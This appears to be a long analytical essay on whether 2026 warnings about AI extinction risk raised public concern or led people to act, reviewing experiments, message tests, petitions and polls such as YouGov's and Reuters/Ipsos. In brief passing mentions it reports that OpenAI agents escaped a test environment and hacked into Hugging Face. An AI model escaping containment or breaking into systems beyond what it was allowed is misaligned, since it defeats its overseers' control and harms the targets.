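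The student's explanation is that people support regulation when they are afraid and also believe it would work. The hopeful article made regulation seem more effective, and readers also found it more credible than the frightening one. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the articles' effects. The experiment randomly assigned which article people read, but not how afraid or hopeful they felt afterwards. People who already favoured regulation may have been more likely to say it would work.

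The student wrote the articles, tested many outcomes without firm predictions, and warned readers about the number of tests and the statistics. Lightspeed Grants, a programme that supports work on existential risk, funded the study. These are reasons to want a larger replication, especially of the comparison between fear and hope.

### Which message people say would move them

The Seismic Foundation, which wants more public pressure for AI regulation, asked people to choose between messages rather than measuring how one message affects opinion. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* explains the method, called maximum difference scaling. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans each answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages picked at random from a list of 18, and people chose the most and the least compelling. The list had three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of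 mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

Of the six message themes, jobs ranked first, children also did very well, and existential risk ranked last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups, although it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about children gave the most consistent results, so campaigners who choose them can worry less about exact wording.

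Forced choices are good at separating messages that people would all rate highly if asked about them one at a time, and they show how far one message beats another. But they don't show how persuasive any message is on its own, so the messages might all persuade many people or all persuade hardly anyone. Seismic did not include a control group that saw no messages, and it did not check whether anyone signed or wrote anything.

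Three messages are also a small sample of what someone could say about extinction. One mental-health message, about an AI that was a good therapist until it made the speaker doubt reality, scored so low that it pulled down its theme's average. Without it, mental health would have scored around zero, the middle of the scale. A badly chosen extinction message could have had the same effect, though the extinction theme scored poorly with most groups, which suggests a more general weakness.

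Seismic has an interest in the result because it had already argued for campaigning on everyday harms. But it also takes extinction seriously, and a high score for extinction would have made its task simpler. It hopes that laws passed in response to everyday harms, such as compulsory safety tests, will also reduce the risk of catastrophe.

They offer three psychological explanations for the low score: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and ignore dangers unconnected to their own lives. They admit they have no direct experimental evidence that any of these applies to AI. The first is hard to reconcile with Hoes and Gilardi's results. If people pushed away reminders of death, reading five headlines about an AI catastrophe should not have made them more convinced that AI could cause one.

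Although the jobs theme did well, people in Seismic's focus groups rarely connected their own job with political action. They cared deeply about work but often thought it was up to them to retrain. People who choose a message about jobs as compelling therefore won't necessarily write to a legislator about it.

The narrative that Engagious recommends after its focus groups in July and August 2026 also leaves future catastrophe until last. It starts with present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then moves on to the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment. Engagious says that this order worked with men and women, liberals and conservatives. Participants in such groups turn a dial as they listen, which shows which moments they like but not what they will do later. If the recommendation is right, campaigners don't have to choose between jobs and extinction, because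 talking about familiar harms first can prepare people to hear about extinction.

### From opinions to signatures

The largest experiment on whether such messages lead to action was about jobs. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in the autumn of 2024. They randomly assigned people to read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about automation and AI by an invented politician, or no statement. The pessimistic politician predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and promised to protect workers. The researchers then asked whether politicians should intervene and offered a choice of three real Change.org petitions, one matching each statement. Public grants from the Italian province of Bolzano supported the work, and the researchers declare no competing interests.

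In the group that read nothing, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 6.7 percentage points but had no significant effect on willingness to sign. The balanced statement raised demand by 4.0 points but reduced willingness to sign by 3.5. The optimistic statement reduced demand by 2.6 points and willingness to sign by 3.0. The claim in the paper's subtitle, that politicising AI reduces the potential for mobilisation, holds only for the balanced and optimistic statements.

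Far fewer people signed a petition than said they would. About 43% of the whole sample chose a petition to support, but only about 3% signed one on the website, or roughly one in 14 of those who had chosen one. Inconvenience may explain part of the gap, because the polling company allowed the link only at the end of the survey. The balanced petition got 52% of the signatures, the pessimistic one 36% and the optimistic one 12%.

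This experiment measured real action, but the researchers could not match signatures to the statements people had read, so it does not show how the pessimistic statement affected signing. Even with matching, the sample would have been too small to detect modest effects reliably. Detecting a rise in signing from 3% to 4% takes about 5,300 people in each group, and the groups here ranged from 2,650 to 3,304. That rise would mean a third more signatures, which would matter a great deal to a campaigner.

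### Why a warning can raise concern and still mobilise poorly

These results can be reconciled because the experiments measured different things. Hoes and Gilardi measured whether extinction headlines changed people's beliefs about extinction, while Seismic measured whether extinction was a stronger reason to act than other concerns. Suppose people rate their worry about jobs at 7 out of 10, and an article raises their worry about extinction from 4 to 5. The article has worked, but a campaigner who wants signatures next week would still do better with jobs.

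The people whose opinions change may also be less likely to act. In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, the pessimistic statement increased concern about job losses mostly among people who had been optimistic about AI. People who have just become worried are probably less likely to sign than people who have been worried for years and don't need the statement to persuade them. The same may be true of the newcomers at Harvard who raised their estimates.

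A warning may also leave people with nothing useful to do. The Oxford results suggest that fear builds more support for a policy when people think the policy would succeed. Coxon's first post names no action for the viewer. Matt Shumer's advice to practise with AI was easy to follow, but it helps the reader rather than any campaign.

The message that changes opinions most may not be the one that changes behaviour most. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) describes large experiments in which people talked with an AI system about political topics. The effects on their attitudes did not correlate with the effects on their actions. These experiments covered politics in general, so they aren't direct evidence about extinction warnings, but they are a good reason not to use ratings of concern to predict whether people will sign petitions.

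Averages can also hide effects on a small number of very committed people. A campaign needs some supporters who will give up evenings and weekends, and warnings about extinction might motivate them more than warnings about jobs, even if the reverse is true for the average person. Seismic's comparison of age groups and voters wouldn't reveal this, because these supporters may come from every group. A few people say they work in AI safety because of Robert Miles's videos, but a survey of a thousand ordinary Americans probably wouldn't detect an effect that rare.

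### Forced reading, fading effects and polite answers

Participants in these experiments read what the researchers gave them. Hou and colleagues paid each person $16.50 and tested their comprehension, while Battiston and colleagues didn't let anyone continue until they had correctly answered questions about the statement. On X, people can scroll past a warning after a few words. If an article raises its readers' concern by 0.3 points, but only one in ten people who see it in a feed read it, the average effect on everyone who sees it is 0.03 points. Those readers would also differ from the participants in the experiments. They may already be worried, which would leave less room for their concern to rise.

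Real feeds could make a warning stronger in other ways. People may see it several times, with thousands of likes and an alarming reply from the company's own head of alignment science. In nearly all these experiments, participants read the warning once and saw no sign of what anyone else thought. The effects measured in the experiments could therefore be larger or smaller than the effects in September 2026.

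Most of the surveys also measured concern within minutes. Battiston and colleagues resurveyed 2,991 of their participants a couple of months later and found no remaining difference in policy preferences between the groups. But with about 750 people in each group, they could reliably detect only a difference of at least about 7 percentage points, slightly more than the largest effect they had found at the start. They would probably have missed an effect that had faded by half.

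Evidence from persuasion on other subjects also suggests that the effects of warnings fade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that the effects of conversations with both AI and human persuaders decayed substantially within months, and that an initial effect on donations was no longer detectable. A conversation with an expert persuader is a much stronger treatment than five headlines, so there is little reason to expect the effect of one extinction article to last longer. Repeated warnings might have a more lasting effect, but none of the experiments on AI risk repeated its warning over weeks.

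Some participants may also guess what answer the researcher wants and give it. This is a greater risk when the same people answer the same question before and after a frightening video, as in the Observatory's tests, than when each person sees one version and doesn't know what the others saw. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (2019), Jonathan Mummolo and Erik Peterson told some participants what the researchers expected to find, and it made little difference to their answers. Paid online survey participants apparently don't try very hard to please researchers, though an audience sitting in front of the author might.

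The size of the reported effects is consistent with this worry. The Observatory found rises of 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10, whereas Hoes and Gilardi, who had a control group and no campaign to support, found a rise of 0.31 on a scale from 1 to 10. Politeness may not explain the whole gap, because the questions differed and a whole article or video should have more effect than a few headlines. But both found that concern rose, so it is hard to dismiss the rise as something only campaigners find.

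### The experiments nobody has run

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to see a real viral warning from X, such as Coxon's thread, and then measured their concern. None seems to have used stories about AI executives either, so there is no direct evidence on whether *The New Yorker*'s investigation of Sam Altman, or any retelling of it, makes people more worried about AI or only about Altman.

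A few tests came close. The Observatory's first round included a YouTube video by PewDiePie, one of the site's best-known creators, but had no comparison group. Hou and colleagues used the real story of Hinton's resignation, but their readers also saw two other alarming texts, so nobody can tell which of the three changed their minds. The Moltbook experiment was about social media, but its participants read an article instead of posts.

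A useful experiment on the Coxon episode would show people one of four versions of an imitation feed: without his post, with the post alone, with the post and its count of likes, or with the post and Evan Hubinger's reply. Comparing the post alone with the post and reply would test the theory that agreement from colleagues made the warning persuasive. Detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations would require about 1,570 people per version, or about 6,300 in all, which is fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited.

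To test how the framing of news about AI executives affects readers, researchers could have one group read about Altman's alleged deceptions, a second read about the laws and company rules that let one person decide so much, and a third read about something unrelated. They would then ask participants who is to blame, what should change, and how worried they are. The answers would show whether Shanto Iyengar's results on poverty carry over to AI.

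The main obstacle is that the most famous warnings are now too familiar to test well. If most of the comparison group has already heard of Coxon, showing the thread to the other group will add little, and the experiment will underestimate the thread's original effect. Researchers could avoid this by preparing the survey in advance and starting it within hours of the next prominent resignation.

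## What polls show about public concern before and after the 2026 warnings

When a pollster asks a question in the same words for several years, the answers can show whether concern changed, but not how a warning affected the people who saw it, because a poll has no comparison group. Few polls about AI have been repeated this way. Our World in Data, which publishes long-run statistics, says most surveys of opinion about AI capture only a single point in time.

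### YouGov's question about the end of the human race

The longest series of polls on extinction comes from the polling company YouGov, which asks Americans how concerned they are, if at all, "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race".

| Interviews | Sample | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 19% | 27% | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 | 18% | 28% | 46% |
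| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 18% | 25% | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 | – | – | 36% |
| March 2025 | – | – | – | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 16% | 27% | 43% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 | 18% | 27% | 45% |

The first poll, from YouGov (2023), had about 20 times as many respondents as most of the later ones. Concern was slightly lower when YouGov (2023) asked again in November 2023, and it had dropped to 36% by the end of 2024, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*. YouGov (2025) reported a rise from 37% to 43% between March and June 2025, and YouGov's *AI* (2026) put concern at 45%, almost the same as three years earlier.

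That last poll ended four days before *The New Yorker* published its investigation of Sam Altman and five months before Jacob Coxon resigned, so neither event can explain the recovery. The alarming posts of February 2026 could have contributed a little, but most of the rise had happened by June 2025.

Concern about AI in general also fell and then rose. The share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026, according to Gallup (2026). People may therefore have been growing warier of AI as a whole rather than of extinction in particular.

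It isn't entirely clear what people mean when they tell YouGov they are concerned. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it* points out that the question doesn't separate how likely extinction is from how bad it would be. Someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand could answer "not very concerned" because extinction is so unlikely, or "very concerned" because everyone would die.

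YouGov did test whether the wording before its question had alarmed people. In the first poll, the question followed one that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". A few days later, YouGov asked again without that introduction and first let people say that AI could not possibly end humanity, which 10% did. The total was 46% in both polls.

Still, naming a danger seems to make people more worried about it. In the second poll, 43% were concerned about the human race ending from any cause, slightly fewer than were concerned about AI ending it. If people were consistent, the first number would be at least as large as the second, because "any cause" includes AI.

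The list of alternatives matters even more. In August 2025, respondents to YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) picked up to three likely causes of human extinction. Only 16% picked robots or AI, compared with 55% for nuclear war and 34% for climate change. Two months earlier, 43% had said they were concerned about AI ending the human race, so many of them evidently thought other causes were more likely.

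Although the total was stable, concern fell among younger adults and rose among older ones, and the two changes roughly cancelled out. Between April 2023 and April 2026, the share of adults under 30 who were concerned about AI ending humanity fell from 60% to 43%, while the share among those aged 65 and over rose from 30% to 44%.

### Liberals and conservatives

Liberals and conservatives now differ more in how much they worry about AI ending humanity. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Even if YouGov had interviewed only 300 liberals each time, the margin of error on the change would be about 8 points, so sampling error alone is very unlikely to explain the 19-point rise.

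It is unclear whether Coxon contributed to this rise, because YouGov's summary of the result doesn't date the interviews. The summary probably came out in September, since YouGov numbers its articles and this one falls between an article on a poll of 28–31 August and another on a poll of 18–21 September. But the interviews could have taken place before Coxon resigned on 8 September.

The split on AI in general was older. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in summer 2023, after ChatGPT came out, and was still 52% in June 2026. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) shows that this share rose from 45% in 2023 to 63% in June 2026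 among liberal Democrats, fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans, and hardly changed among moderates in both parties.

The parties were still close on extinction in April 2026, when YouGov found 52% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans concerned, a gap well within sampling error. The gap may have widened over the summer, or ideology may divide people on this question more than party does, as Pew's figures for moderates suggest.

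The split makes it harder to detect any effect of the September warnings. Senator Bernie Sanders endorsed them, and President Trump called them a "hoax". If voters follow politicians they like, the same warning could raise concern on the left and lower it on the right, and the national total might not change.

### Why the September polls don't form a trend

Pollsters responded quickly to the September warnings. The table includes the main national polls from that month and one from October.

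| Poll | Interviews | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | 2,064 adults, 13–15 September | Size of the risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% said at least "moderate" |
| CBS News/YouGov | 2,051 adults, 16–18 September | Whether AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most worried that they will |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 1,277 adults, four days to 20 September | AI's impact on society | 39% negative, 11% positive |
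| Economist/YouGov | 18–21 September | How serious the risks of AI are | "Very serious" for 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans |
| Quinnipiac | Released 30 September | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos | October | Risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% said "high" |

Politico's results are in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), the Reuters results are in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, and the October results are in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The other results come from CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) and the Quinnipiac University Poll.

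Concern about extinction was 45% in YouGov's April poll, 73% in Quinnipiac's September poll and 33% in an October poll. The three polls used different questions, so the apparent rise of 28 points and the fall of 40 points within a few weeks probably did not happen.

Quinnipiac asked about AI that "could potentially threaten human survival", which is a weaker claim than YouGov's "will cause the end of the human race". YouGov also recorded 18% of people as "not sure", whereas Quinnipiac's figures leave only about 2% without an opinion. Excluding these people raises YouGov's 45% to 54% and Quinnipiac's 73% to 74%, so the treatment of undecided people could account for about 8 points of the 28-point gap. The October poll reported only people who called the risk "high", so its figure can leave out people who are quite concerned but wouldn't go that far.

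Politico's 63% combines the 17% who thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, the 20% who saw a significant risk and the 26% who saw a moderate one. The Russian news agency Interfax also reports that 15% thought the risk was very small, 7% thought there was none and 15% didn't know. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* accurately summarised the result as 63% seeing at least a moderate risk. But "moderate" could mean 1% to one person and 30% to another. Excluding those who answered "moderate", the total is 37%, much closer to October's 33%.

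Even polls by the same company can't always be compared. Ipsos found in September that 39% of Americans thought AI was having a negative impact on society, and in October that 57% thought it was bad for society. But half of the September respondents weren't sure or didn't answer, while nearly everyone in October chose a side. YouGov conducted two of the September polls, for CBS and the Economist, a few days apart. CBS reported that views didn't closely follow partisanship, while the Economist poll found a 24-point gap between Democrats and Republicans.

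Support for slowing AI down also varies with the question. CBS found that very few people wanted to stop AI completely. In Quinnipiac's poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Politico found that 48% wanted a pause, and Reuters found that 55% thought slowing down would be a good thing. These answers are compatible, since a person can favour a pause and oppose a permanent ban.

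Small changes in wording may matter less than what a poll asks about. In April 2023, YouGov randomly gave people one of three versions of a question about a six-month pause. Support was 57% with no arguments, 61% with the argument for a pause and 60% with arguments from both sides. The larger differences between the September polls probably come more from asking about different things than from one pollster's scarier wording.

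### Testing a three-point rise

The best comparisons use the same pollster and the same question before and after 8 September, and the Reuters/Ipsos polls come closest to that. In those polls, the share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since Reuters/Ipsos began asking the question in March.

Each poll interviews a sample, so the result would vary a little even if nobody changed their mind. Reuters gives the September poll a margin of error of 3 points. The margin on the *difference* between two polls is larger, because both of them could be off. If the August poll had about 1,280 respondents, like the September one, the margin is

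1.96 × √(0.36 × 0.64 / 1,280 + 0.39 × 0.61 / 1,277) ≈ 0.038

or nearly 4 points. The rise of 3 points is therefore compatible with anything from a fall of about 1 point to a rise of about 7. If opinion hadn't changed at all, two such polls would still differ by 3 points or more roughly one time in eight.

The true margin is probably a bit larger. The formula assumes a simple random sample, but pollsters weight their respondents to match the population, which usually adds some error. Combining two published margins of 3 points gives a margin of 4.2 points.

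"The highest since March" doesn't add much either. If Reuters asked every month and opinion never changed, the latest of seven readings would still be the highest one time in seven by chance.

Opinion may still have changed. Three per cent of American adults is about 8 million people, so a real rise of that size would matter. But Reuters would need about 4,100 people in each poll to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With 1,280, it has that chance only if the rise is about 5.4 points or more.

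When Quinnipiac repeated another question in September, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, which the pollster describes as little changed from March. So a post with well over 100 million views, a week of television coverage and a public debate about human extinction did not produce a large, obvious shift on either question.

Both questions are about AI in general, though. Someone whom Coxon convinced that AI might kill everyone in 2030 could still expect it to be useful in daily life until then. A better test would compare answers to YouGov's extinction question from late August and mid-September, with the dates and totals published for both.

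### Salience and the midterms

People can believe that AI threatens humanity and still vote on other issues. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters, taken between 29 May and 3 June 2026, in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues.

A quarter of voters expected extinction but did not put AI in their top two issues, which leaves about 2% who did both. AI was therefore a top issue for about 7% of the people who expected it to end humanity (2 out of 27) and for between 5% and 6% of everyone else (4 out of 73). Rounding makes these figures imprecise, but expecting extinction seems to have hardly affected whether people treated AI as a political priority.

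Saying that people "don't care" is too strong. They could choose only two issues, so someone who ranked AI third, behind the cost of living and healthcare, would count as not caring. Others may care a lot but doubt that politicians can do anything about it. And many people who call extinction likely may not have thought much about what it would mean.

Jain argues that the danger seems theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives, and compares it to abortion. Polls showed that ending *Roe v. Wade* was unpopular, but they didn't show how badly it would hurt Republicans until it happened. If Jain is right, a serious accident could make AI a far more important issue to the public than another warning could.

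Other dangers from AI also worry people more than extinction does. In YouGov's April 2026 poll, 63% were very concerned about misleading deepfakes, 45% about AI replacing human jobs and 18% about the end of the human race. In the October poll by ABC, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos, taken after the warnings, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 65% of it eliminating many jobs. Extinction came last of the reported risks, at 33%.

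September's warnings don't seem to have made AI a leading issue in the 3 November midterm elections. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026), published by Gallup on 29 October, reported that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war led voters' priorities. AI could still have become a priority for more voters. A rise from 6% to 12%, for example, would double its salience but leave it far from the top. Measuring such a change would require repeating The Argument's top-two question, which nobody seems to have done since Coxon resigned.

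Candidates did talk about AI, and according to Pew, both parties were debating data centres, regulation and jobs in September. These are mostly present concerns, although regulation can also address extinction risk. After the election, Transformer judged that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. An issue can be prominent in a campaign because candidates and donors care about it, even if few voters rank it first.

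### Other causes of a rise in September

Suppose a better poll did show that concern rose in September. Coxon's post would be only one possible cause.

Concern was already rising. YouGov's figure rose 8 points between March 2025 and April 2026. At the same average pace, it would have reached about 48% by mid-September without any new warning. A poll that found 48% would be evidence of a continuing trend, though a careless headline writer could easily credit the result to Coxon.

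In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test and hacked into another company, Hugging Face. People already knew about this in August, so it can't easily explain a rise in concern between August and September, but it could explain some of any rise since the spring.

The effect of AI executives' calls for a slowdown is harder to separate from that of Coxon's post. Dario Amodei published his essay on 12 September, and the first of the September polls began the next day, so all of the September polls measured the combined effect of the resignation, the replies from Coxon's colleagues, Amodei's essay and the news coverage of all three. Reuters found that 69% of Americans had followed the news about companies calling for a slowdown. Some people may have ignored a 27-year-old researcher but paid attention when the head of the company agreed.

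Worry about jobs was also growing. In *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, Saad (2026) reported that 27% of workers feared technology could make their jobs obsolete, up 7 points in a year. Pew found that the share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in June 2026, with nearly all of the increase among Democrats. In March, 70% gave a similar answer to Quinnipiac University (2026). CBS found that people who expect AI to take jobs are also more pessimistic about it in other ways. Fear for their jobs may therefore make people answer questions about human survival more pessimistically, or a gloomy view of AI may produce both.

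Opposition to data centres could have a similar effect, but Talking Points Memo argues that it is a separate channel of hostility to AI.

Publication dates also cause confusion. Pew interviewed people in June but published its figures on Democrats and Republicans on 16 September, eight days after Coxon resigned. On 20 October, Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reported that AI had entered the top ten of Chapman University's annual survey of American fears for the first time. Fear of AI harming the political process came third and fear of it hurting the economy seventh. Chapman had collected the answers in the spring, so they reflect how much people feared AI before the September warnings.

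### How to isolate the effect of media exposure

A pollster already interviewing people on 8 September could compare answers given just before Coxon's post with answers from the next three days. Jobs and data centres change little in that time, and Amodei hadn't yet published his essay. The poll would need about 1,560 people in each group to reliably detect a rise from 45% to 50%. Even then, the comparison couldn't separate the effect of the post from that of OpenAI's announcement the same day that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

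Interviewing the same people repeatedly would reveal more than separate polls do. If one American in ten became more worried in September and another one in ten became less worried, two separate polls could show no change, while repeat interviews would show that a fifth of the public had changed their level of worry. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) already has a suitable baseline, because it questioned about 1,300 adults on AI in February and March 2026 and largely the same people again in June and July. A third round in the autumn could show whose concern rose.

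Even if concern rose more among people who saw Coxon's post than among people who didn't, it would be hard to tell whether the post caused the difference. The people who saw it may also have been more likely to read some other story that raised their concern.

Random assignment solves this problem, and a pollster could use it on real news. When the next prominent warning appears, the pollster could send a link to a news report about it to a randomly chosen half of a panel. Some people would ignore the link, and some in the other half would read about the warning anyway. Suppose 50% of the first half and 20% of the second end up reading about it, and a week later concern is 1.5 points higher in the first half. The estimated effect on the people who read about the warning because of the link is then

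1.5 / (0.50 − 0.20) = 5 points

Other news would affect both halves equally, as long as the link changes people's opinions only by getting them to read about the warning.

The drawback is that reliably detecting a difference of 1.5 points takes about 17,000 people in each half. About 6,200 in each half would be enough if the pollster had asked the same people the same question beforehand and their two answers correlated at 0.8. That is still a large panel, but YouGov interviewed more people in a single day in April 2023.
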